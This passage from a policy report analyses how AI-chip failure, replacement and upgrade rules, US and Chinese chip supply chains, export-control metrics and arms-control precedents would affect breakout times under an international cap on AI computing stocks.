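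Claims about energy efficiency vary even more. The Princeton note cites a Silicon Data index in which Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is roughly 25 times as efficient as older chips. That figure is hard to reconcile with the much smaller gain per watt between Meta's designs, unless it reflects a particular task or number format. Patel and Nishball (2025) caution in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that comparing the H100's generation with Blackwell is less simple than Nvidia suggests.

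### What carries over to a cap

The swings in H100 rents did not change the breakout time for anyone who owned the chips. Higher rents make a breakout more expensive, because the owner gives up that income while using the chips for the forbidden run. For the 145-day run on 100,000 H100s, the lost rent would be about $1.1 billion at the September 2026 price and $730 million at the December 2025 price. That difference would matter little to a state that expected a decisive advantage.

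If a cap stopped all production, chips would largely stop becoming obsolete, because owners would have nothing newer to switch to. An H100's market value could rise because no more were being made, or fall if the agreement also banned the uses that made it valuable. Physical failures would still reduce the number of working chips.

Negotiators could make a serious mistake if they treated a chip's accounting life as its physical life. If replacements are spread evenly, an accounting life of 5.5 years implies that a party with 100,000 chips needs about 18,200 replacements a year. If only 2% of its chips fail each year, it needs 2,000. It could use the other 16,200 to replace working chips with faster ones, which is nearly what the producer does in the two-party example.

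Old buildings might slow such upgrades. A producer whose permitted chips sit in halls that supply 20 kilowatts per rack would have to install new power and cooling before it could use Nvidia's latest racks. Inspectors could probably see that work. But the obstacle is temporary, and a producer that had already built modern data centers wouldn't face it.

### What could shorten a chip's life

A party that knows it can't replace its chips might use them lightly until it decides to break out, and then run them as hard as it can. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says that training a large model for months puts more sustained stress on hardware than conventional data center equipment is designed for. Delta's staff noticed that one common fault, in a small processor that manages each GPU, tended to appear during demanding AI tests. Failure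 rates measured on lightly used machines may therefore underestimate how often chips fail during a breakout.

Age could also raise the failure rate. An Ampere chip has up to 512 spare memory rows, and once a section of memory has used up its share, the next fault there can't be repaired the same way. But many of Delta's worst faults appeared during initial testing, so a stock of chips that had already been through that testing would have lost some of its weakest. Real losses might be low for years and then climb, though a constant yearly percentage is more convenient to assume.

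A chip's surroundings also affect how long it lasts. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* reports an analysis of Titan's failures in which a chip's lifespan depended on its position in the cabinets. An operator with good cooling and careful maintenance might lose fewer chips than a rival using the same chip model.

A lack of spare parts could reduce usable computing power more than chip failures alone. AI chips usually work in servers of eight, which also need memory, power supplies and network links. Suppose that 1% of chips die each year, and that each dead chip puts its whole server out of service. After five years, only about 67% of the chips would still be usable, and a breakout that takes 12 months with every chip working would take 17.9 months. If technicians could combine working chips from damaged servers, about 95% would be usable and the breakout would take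 12.6 months.

If the MIRI draft's ban on salvaging parts without permission also kept owners from rebuilding damaged servers, a party without its own supply of parts would lose computing power much faster than its chips failed. The parties could agree to let everyone buy fans, power supplies and ordinary cables, which add no computing power. Fast network equipment would be riskier to allow, because it could also help a violator link hidden sites.

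A failed memory stack is harder to deal with because manufacturers package it with the processor. A party would probably have to replace the whole accelerator, even if the processor still worked. Memory caused about a third of the GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's run, though some of those chips may have recovered.

Software is the remaining limit. Nvidia's driver, the program that lets a computer control its GPUs, is proprietary, and outsiders can't inspect its source code. If Nvidia stopped supporting a GPU model or a party lost access to updates, that party's engineers might be unable to fix bugs and security flaws or to use new training methods that rely on newer software or number formats.

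A working chip could still run old software after losing support. The V100 is almost ten years old, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that it can still run some medium-sized language models. A party planning a breakout could keep a tested copy of everything its chips need, isolated from outside networks. Losing support would make it harder to benefit from later algorithms, but the other side couldn't count on it to make the old chips harmless by a particular date.

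## Which parties can replace their own chips

A party that loses 1% to 5% of its chips a year can keep its stock at full size if it can make or buy that many new ones. In the two-party example, one side had all the factories. But neither the United States nor China, the most likely parties to a cap, makes advanced accelerators entirely at home, and they rely on other countries for different parts of the work.

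Making an AI chip takes four steps. A company designs the chip, a factory makes the logic die, a memory maker supplies HBM, and a packaging plant joins the die and memory into a finished accelerator. The step with the least capacity limits total output, so a party that can do only three of the four at home can't replace any chips without foreign help.

### American designs, Asian factories

American companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the most powerful AI chips, but TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. The first reached volume production at the end of 2024, according to remarks by TSMC's managers on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. Its four-nanometer process can make Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Blackwell, but not the newest, Rubin, which needs a three-nanometer process.

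TSMC's managers expected the second Arizona factory to reach volume production in the second half of 2027. Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that a third factory would receive its equipment in September 2027 and that TSMC was preparing the site of a fourth. TSMC planned to break ground on a fifth phase on December 4, 2026, and has pledged a total of $265 billion to American chipmaking, according to *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (The Korea Times, 2026). The first factory took more than four years from announcement to volume production, so the fifth phase may not make chips until around 2030.

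High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from South Korean companies. South Korea's SK Hynix and the American company Micron together have close to 80% of the market, and South Korea's Samsung has roughly the other 20%, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. All three companies had sold their entire 2026 output in advance. A purely American supply would depend on how much HBM Micron could make in the United States.

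Nvidia has tried to secure its supply with contracts. By October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory deals, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Such contracts help against rival buyers but wouldn't help if a war or blockade stopped deliveries.

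Packaging may be the weakest step. Almost all leading American AI chips use a TSMC technique called CoWoS, which places the logic die and the memory side by side on a shared base. When TSMC's managers described their Arizona plans, they were still applying for permits for an advanced packaging plant. Until such a plant opens, logic dies from Arizona will probably have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

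### More steps at home in China

Chinese companies can do all four steps, though they do two of them poorly. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese accelerators. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own designs.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the logic dies. Export controls keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The best process it has in mass production is a seven-nanometer process, which fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a five-nanometer process before the end of the decade.

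SMIC also has a lower yield, which is the share of manufactured chips that work. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Yields are lowest for large dies, because each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a small phone chip would yield 12% on a die of 800 square millimeters. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400.

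Low yields matter less if a factory has spare capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this estimate conservative. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, so SemiAnalysis expected logic chip production to stop being the bottleneck.

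Memory is now the bottleneck. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced almost no HBM in 2025. Chinese companies relied on more than ten million foreign HBM stacks they had bought before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much still depended on foreign memory. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

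| Ascend chip | Number made in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, and slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei also used foreign logic dies, reportedly obtaining 2.9 million from TSMC through 2024 despite American controls. In every known teardown of an Ascend chip by October 2025, analysts found TSMC dies and Korean memory, so IFP thought China might not yet have made any Ascends in volume by itself. The Ascend 950 probably relies much more on SMIC.

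Packaging is one of China's strengths because foreign chip companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms for decades. But many of the machines in Chinese factories are foreign, and China still buys large amounts of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. IFP cites an analyst who thinks China is unlikely to make competitive immersion lithography machines, the type SMIC relies on, within ten years. If the foreign suppliers left, China could probably keep making chips for some time, but its output would eventually fall without spare parts and servicing.

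### The Institute for Progress estimate

In *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, Hudson Institute senior fellow David Feith put American AI chip production for that year at roughly 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000 (Feith 2026). A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia B300, which IFP counts as about 3.8 H100s.

The figures come from IFP's October 2025 paper. IFP took Nvidia's projected revenue from AI chips, $154.7 billion for roughly the 2025 calendar year, and divided it between Blackwells and H100s at assumed prices, which gave 2.31 million B300-equivalents. Nvidia used 63% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and nearly all the rest went to other American designers, so IFP divided by 0.63 to get 3.67 million for all American designs.

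For 2026, IFP assumed that Nvidia's installed stock would grow 2.3-fold, from 3.34 million to 7.68 million, and divided the increase by 0.63 again to get 6.89 million. This figure is a projection of past growth and counts American designs wherever TSMC makes them, so it doesn't measure what the United States could produce alone.

The American figure may be too low. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while IFP's method implies about 16 million.

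The range for Huawei comes from two conflicting forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut production from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000. Bloomberg expected production to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

Both estimates now look low. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, about 45% above IFP's upper figure. The estimate also matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, tested a case in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made that many.

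Even so, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and McGuire gets about 4% when he assumes two million Ascends. The estimates depend more on the number format used to rate the chips than on who makes the forecast. IFP later put the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21-fold with Blackwells rated in an 8-bit format and 49-fold with them rated in a 4-bit format.

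IFP, Feith and McGuire all argue for strict export controls, and low estimates of Chinese output support their argument that controls work. Epoch AI's report is mainly a forecast, and its higher estimate still gives Huawei a tiny share. The broad comparison therefore doesn't seem to depend on the authors' policy views, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

### How long each side would take to renew its stock

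Under a cap that freezes chip stocks, a party only has to make enough chips to maintain the stock it already has. It doesn't have to match its rival's production.

IFP's projection for Nvidia implies a stock of about 12.2 million B300-equivalents, or 46 million H100-equivalents, of all American-designed chips at the end of 2026, including those in other countries. For China, Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips amounted to about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. That suggests a total of about two million, and 2026 production would add roughly another million, bringing the total to three million. This figure is very rough because the estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

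The table below uses these two stocks. Its results are calculated for this report.

| Source of replacement chips | Yearly output, in H100-equivalents | Time to renew the whole stock | Share of output needed if 5% of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American designs, 2026 | 26.1 million | 1.8 years | 9% |
| Huawei, all memory sources, 2026 | 880,000 | 3.4 years | 17% |
| Huawei, Chinese memory of any kind, 2026 | 500,000 | 6 years | 30% |
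| Huawei, IFP's lower estimate, 2026 | 235,000 | 13 years | 64% |
| Huawei, Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 120,000 | 25 years | 125% |

China makes few chips but also has few to replace. If 5% of China's chips failed each year, Huawei could make up the lost computing power with about two months of its 2026 output. At that failure rate, Huawei would fall short only if it had to use Chinese HBM for every replacement. With only Chinese HBM, it could still keep up if no more than 4% failed each year.

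The replacement chips would be slower, however. An Ascend 950 does about half as many operations per second as an H100. Suppose a party has 100,000 H100s and a breakout time of 12 months. If 5% fail each year and it replaces each failed chip with one Ascend 950, it will have the computing power of about 88,700 H100s after five years, and its breakout time will be 13.5 months. Without replacements, it would be 15.5 months. To keep its breakout time at 12 months, the party would need permission to install two Ascends for each H100 that fails.

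Upgrading is also much harder for China. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. If it succeeds, the 960 will roughly equal an H100 and the 970 will be about twice as fast. An owner of working H100s would therefore gain little computing power by replacing them with Ascends before 2029. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area, so most of the planned improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, which could lower yields again.

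The United States could upgrade immediately. It could replace a fifth of its stock each year, as the producer does in the two-party example, with about 35% of the 2026 output of American-designed chips. Nvidia's best chip is already about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. With current supplies, both countries can replace failed chips, but only the United States can replace old chips with much better ones.

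The example also assumed equal stocks. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the parties froze what they had at the end of 2026, the United States would start with more than ten times China's computing power. In the example, five years of unequal replacement produced only a fourfold gap. If the parties agreed on equal stocks at the American level, China couldn't fill its quota, let alone maintain it.

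### If Taiwan's factories stopped

A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could cut off Taiwan's output. The American side would then lose most of its logic dies and probably nearly all of its advanced packaging.

The United States wouldn't need to restore full production to maintain a frozen stock. If 5% of the chips failed each year, replacing them would take 9% of 2026 output, and if 2% failed, it would take 3.5%. Arizona might be able to supply that many logic dies, but they couldn't replace failed chips until someone had a plant to package them and attach Korean memory. Until then, the United States would be the party that could not replace its chips.

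China would lose much less, because it no longer has open access to TSMC and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of TSMC dies in 2026. China could keep making Ascend chips with SMIC's dies and Chinese memory. This would reverse the roles in the two-party example, although the effect on breakout times would be small at first. After two years at a 5% annual failure rate, a 12-month run would take the United States 13.3 months. The United States would also start with a far larger stock of chips.

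A longer interruption would matter more, particularly if the replacement rule let China install better chips as Huawei developed them. The United States could prepare by keeping spares outside Taiwan. To cover three years of failures at 5% a year, it would need spares equal to about 15% of the stock, which factories could make in just over three months at the 2026 rate. China might object, since the spares could also speed up an American breakout.

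### If the United States sold H200s to China

The H200 computes about as fast as the H100. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Commerce Department issued a rule for case-by-case licenses. IFP calculated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

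IFP thought a million H200s would give China about four times as much computing power as it could manufacture in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher, and a million H200s would only slightly exceed it. McGuire thought sales of three million would give China more computing power in one year than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Under a cap, the same sales would supply China for much longer. If 5% of China's stock failed each year, a million H200s could replace more than six years of failures. They would also be as fast as the H100s they replaced, so China wouldn't have to install two chips for each one that failed. While sales continued, both parties could replace their failed chips, though China would depend on its rival for the best replacements.

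Such a supply can be fragile. Washington granted export licenses in 2026, but the Chinese government restricted purchases and Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). In November, Nvidia told investors that its forecast assumed no revenue from data center chips in China, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported. Either government can therefore end the trade, so a guaranteed supply under a cap would need stronger protection than an ordinary export license.

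One American objection to the sales is that making chips for China delays chips for the United States. In 2026 chip factories had more orders than they could fill, and IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s. At that rate, the United States would give up 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The objection would largely no longer apply if a cap held production near replacement level, because factories would have enough spare capacity to supply both countries.

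Huang argues that banning all sales would push China to develop its own chips. He has a financial interest in selling to China, but his argument would matter to negotiators because China would have less reason to build factories that could also support a breakout if it bought its replacement chips. IFP thinks a ban would have minimal effect on China's chip development, because a lack of equipment and memory limits Chinese chipmakers much more than a lack of customers does, and the Chinese government would protect their market anyway. Feith adds that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the recent controls.

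### If China made more memory

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that this would let Huawei make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. At that rate, replacing China's 2026 stock of AI chips would take about three years, compared with 25 years at the 2026 rate.

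Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over those two years, but its advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to nine-fold. The 1% figure is important in a race, but under a cap on existing stocks it matters more that China could replace its own failed chips several times over without foreign memory.

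The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. In a rough calculation, Epoch AI assumed that China would process two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, but some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, enough to replace China's 2026 stock in two to three months. Both countries could then replace their own chips and use a loose replacement rule to upgrade quickly, which would shorten both breakout times.

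China's ability to replace its own chips depends partly on machines it can't yet make. IFP wants the United States and its allies to ban all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines needed for advanced chips and to tighten controls on HBM. Feith also wants stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. If these measures worked, China would remain the weaker producer for longer. If they also stopped the servicing of China's existing machines, it might eventually be unable to replace even the chips that fail.

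IFP and Feith want to keep the United States ahead in a race, which is a different aim from making an agreement last. Tighter controls would make China more likely to expect to fall behind under a cap that allows replacement with faster chips, and so more likely to refuse such a cap. They could also give American negotiators something to offer, since access to equipment or a guaranteed supply of chips would be worth more to China if it couldn't make its own.

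## Whether a cap should count chips, age or performance

The American lead in chipmaking would matter more under a cap on the number of chips than under a cap on total computing power, because the United States could upgrade its whole stock without increasing the number of chips. It would gain nothing by upgrading if the cap limited total computing power.

The table below gives breakout times in months at the end of the fifth year under several cap rules, before any gains from better algorithms. It uses the two-party example, in which a producer and a non-producer each start with 100,000 identical chips and a breakout time of 12 months. The producer can install up to 20,000 new chips a year, and 5% of the original chips fail each year.

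| Rule | Producer | Non-producer | Relative breakout time | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3.8 | 15.5 | 4.1 | Serial numbers |
| Number of chips, none more than twice as fast as the originals | 6.4 | 15.5 | 2.4 | Serial numbers and the speed of each model |
| Number of chips, with retirement at five years | 3.8 | No chips left | None | Dates of manufacture, destruction of old chips |
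| Number of chips, with older chips counting for less | 3.7 | 15.5 | 4.2 | Dates of manufacture |
| Number of chips, with current models replacing only failed chips | 8.2 | 15.5 | 1.9 | Every reported failure |
| Vintage, with the same model replacing each failed chip | 12.0 | 15.5 | 1.3 | Every reported failure and the model of each new chip |
| Total performance | 12.0 | 15.5 | 1.3 | Speed of each model, destruction of replaced chips |
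| Total performance, with guaranteed supply to the non-producer | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | The same, plus deliveries |
| Total performance, falling 5% a year | 15.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | Speed of each model, destruction of surplus chips |
| No production | 15.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | Factories and stored parts |
| No production, with a fifth of each stock set aside as spares | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | Factories, stored parts and seals on the spares |

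### Limits on the number of chips

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest rule to verify. Inspectors could give each accelerator a number, record its location and check later that it is still there. But the producer can replace every chip on the list with a faster one while staying within the limit.

SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had the same weakness. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, but Article IV (reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*) let both sides modernize and replace their missiles and launchers. The United States had already developed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, and the negotiators didn't restrict it. Warhead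 numbers kept growing, which seriously undercut the agreement's value.

Multiple warheads made each missile launcher more powerful, much as faster chips make each slot in a data center more powerful. In both cases the side with better technology gains first. The Soviet Union built its own multiple-warhead missiles within a few years, but a party without advanced chip factories may have no way to catch up.

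The SALT negotiators did limit some improvements. Article II of the 1972 agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). SALT II, signed in 1979, added a 32% limit on increases in a missile silo's internal volume (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

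A similar limit for chips would set a maximum speed. If no replacement could be more than twice as fast as the original chips, the producer's breakout time after five years would be 6.4 months instead of 3.8. It would settle at six months once every chip had reached the maximum.

Negotiators would also have to define a chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies in one package, and Cerebras makes a single processor from almost a whole silicon wafer. A producer could get around a limit on packages by putting more dies in each one, or a limit on dies by making each die larger.

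### Limits based on age

An age rule can set a maximum age, which forces owners to retire old chips, or a minimum age, which stops them from replacing chips that are still fairly new. The two have opposite effects on the balance between the parties.

The producer in the example already replaces a fifth of its stock each year, so a maximum age of five years wouldn't make it retire chips any faster. The non-producer would have to destroy chips it couldn't replace. If its chips ranged evenly from new to four years old at the start, it would retire a fifth of them each year. After four years it would need about six years to break out, and after five it would have no chips left.

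China would be in a similar but less extreme position. Using Chinese memory and producing chips at its 2026 rate, Huawei would take about six years to replace the country's stock, so a five-year age limit would shrink the stock.

A milder rule would count old chips for less instead of banning them. If each chip counted for ten percentage points less every year, a five-year-old chip would count as half a chip. The producer could fill the room this frees under the cap each year and own about 153,000 chips after five years. Its breakout time would be 3.7 months, slightly shorter than under a plain count, because it could keep its old chips alongside the new ones.

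The non-producer would have even more room under the cap, because its 77,400 surviving chips would count as only 38,700, but it could fill that room only with imports. If it managed to import 61,300 of the newest chips in the fifth year, its breakout time would fall to 2.8 months, less than the producer's. A party could therefore leave its allowance unused for years and fill it with the best available chips shortly before a breakout.

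Discounting older chips isn't justified by what they could contribute to a breakout, because chips don't slow down as they lose market value.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a minimum age for replacing battleships. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the parties stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and could afterward replace a ship once it was 20 years old. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of each fleet to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. A new battleship could not weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

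Under the treaty, a navy that wanted larger ships had to accept fewer of them, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Britain could build two new battleships during the ten-year break, but it had to dispose of four older ones when they were finished. A navy could also add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship, but only to protect it against attacks from the air or from submarines.

A minimum age for replacing working chips would slow the producer, because it could replace younger chips only if they had failed. If it replaced failed chips with current models, its breakout time after five years would be 8.2 months. But the minimum would have to be longer than the agreement. If all the original chips were new at the start and the minimum were five years, the producer could replace the entire stock on the fifth anniversary. If it had enough chips ready, its breakout time would drop to 2.1 months.

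The parties could lengthen the minimum before that happened. Under the 1936 naval treaty, a battleship counted as old at 26 years (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

Any age rule depends on a date the owner has reason to misreport. It also has to define when a chip's age begins. The last A100s Nvidia made, for instance, were new chips with a four-year-old design.

If owners can replace only failed chips, they also have a reason to report working chips as broken. A producer that persuaded inspectors to accept a 20% failure rate could install 20,000 current-model chips a year. That would bring its breakout time back to 3.8 months, the same as under a rule with no minimum age.

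### Limits based on vintage

The producer would gain much less from false reports if every replacement had to be the same model as the chip it replaced. Under this vintage limit, the producer's breakout time stays at 12 months, while the non-producer's rises to 15.5 months because it has no source of replacements.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used such a limit for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. *Annex I* of the deal, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its main enrichment plant. Iran had to store its surplus machines where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor them continuously. It could replace a failed centrifuge with a stored one "of the same type on a one-for-one basis", but the agency had to confirm that the machine was broken before Iran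 removed it.

The deal also barred Iran from making new IR-1 centrifuges until the number in storage fell to 500. After that, Iran could make them only as fast as centrifuges were breaking down, and only enough to keep 500 in storage.

Iran could accept this rule because it had many spare centrifuges. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), the deal cut installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, so roughly 12,000 must have gone into storage.

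Parties to a compute cap might not have spares of the right model. A producer would then have to keep an old production line open to make a few thousand chips a year, or make the spares in advance. The rule would also need an exception for parties that can't make or buy their original models. China, for instance, can't make H100s, and one Ascend 950 for each failed H100 would replace only about half the lost performance.

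A manufacturer could try to evade the limit by improving a chip without changing its name. If the replacements were secretly 20% faster than the originals, the producer's breakout time after five years would be 11.5 months, because it would have replaced fewer than a quarter of its chips. If the rule also let it replace working chips, all 100,000 could be 20% faster and its breakout time would be ten months. The rule should therefore cover only failed chips.

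The Iran deal guarded against hidden improvements by requiring an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1 centrifuge and two newer types. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would similarly need to test some replacement chips instead of relying on their labels.

### Limits on total performance

A limit on total performance produces the same breakout times as a vintage limit, but each party can choose which chips to use. The producer can replace two of its original chips with one that is twice as fast. China could replace each failed H100 with two Ascend 950s, so it wouldn't need an exception.

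This freedom allows a smaller stock. A chip from the fifth year is 5.7 times as fast as an original, so about 17,700 of them do the work of 100,000. They fit in fewer buildings and may use far less electricity. The whole stock would need about 18 megawatts instead of 100 if each chip drew as much power as an H100, or about 35 if each drew twice as much.

A smaller stock is easier for inspectors to count, but hidden chips become more dangerous as chips improve. Satellites might miss a site with 10,000 H100s. A site that size would need ten years with the original chips to finish a run that takes the declared stock 12 months, but 21 months with chips from the fifth year. Monitors would therefore have to track new chips more carefully each year, even though the legal total stayed the same.

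They would also have to make sure owners destroy the chips they replace. If the producer upgraded its entire stock and secretly kept 20,000 of the 100,000 originals, its breakout time would fall from 12 months to 10.

Software could hide extra performance in chips that inspectors have counted. Suppose a manufacturer sells a chip that runs at half its full speed until someone enters a code. Under a cap on total performance, the producer could own twice as many of these chips as full-speed ones. If it unlocked them all on the day it broke the agreement, its breakout time would be six months. Inspectors would need to examine the design, or at least find out what the circuits could do without the restriction.

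### How US export rules measure performance

A performance total needs a unit, and US export rules already use one called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data center hardware installer Introl, gives the same TPP for the H200. In an 8-bit format, an H100 does twice as many operations per second with half as many bits in each, so its TPP is unchanged.

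Anyone can calculate TPP from a datasheet, which makes it convenient for officials, but manufacturers can also see exactly which specifications to avoid. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, which could do as many 16-bit operations per second as the originals.

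A year later the US government dropped the test for data links. The revised rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) was at least 5.92. This second test covered small, advanced chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but moved data to and from memory faster.

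The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, changed them again in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to export certain chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. Introl calculates that AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the TPP limit.

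Products cluster just below a threshold because a small difference in speed can decide whether the manufacturer may sell them. A cap on total performance counts every operation, so a chip just below some threshold has no special advantage. Manufacturers would instead try to improve whatever the performance measure leaves out.

TPP leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and about 43% more memory bandwidth. TPP also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which Nvidia reduced in the A800 and H800. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so slow links leave some of them waiting for data. If better memory and links let the producer use 50% of its chips' peak speed instead of 40%, its breakout time would fall from 12 months to 9.6 with no change in TPP.

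Number formats cause a different problem. A party that can train its forbidden model in 8-bit operations might finish in half the time another party needs with 16-bit operations, even if their chips have the same TPP. The choice of format can also change the comparison between two countries' chips, as it did in the Institute for Progress's estimates of the American lead. Negotiators would have to decide how to account for formats before they could agree on equal totals.

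BIS fills some of these gaps by requiring more information. An exporter must report a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, data link speed and peak power use, and explain any changes since the model's launch. An independent American laboratory must confirm the main specifications before each shipment, though it may test only a sample, which it chooses itself. If 5% of a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the test could still miss a software lock that the manufacturer put on every chip.

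Governments have also used TPP to limit totals. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP, equal to about 49,900 H100s, for each country that was neither a close American ally nor under a US arms embargo. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the doubled cap as up to 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs".

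The fact sheet had to specify today's chips because the cap would have covered fewer chips as they improved. If a country bought chips 5.7 times as fast as an H100, its 790 million TPP would cover only about 8,800 of them. The cap limited imports and did not come from an arms control agreement, but it shows that a government was willing to write a national limit in TPP.

The AI Diffusion Rule doesn't show how well its limit would have worked, because the government never enforced it, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank MP-IDSA, had warned that ambiguities in how the rule set national allocations could make it hard to implement.

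The November rule sets a different total. It requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one if they share resources and workloads. Without that provision, a company could rent 750 H100s at each of 100 data centers and combine them.

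A compute cap would need similar rules, because a party might rent computing power abroad that a count of chips on its own territory would miss. Rented chips would be less reliable for a breakout because the host country could switch them off, but a secret run might finish before anyone noticed.

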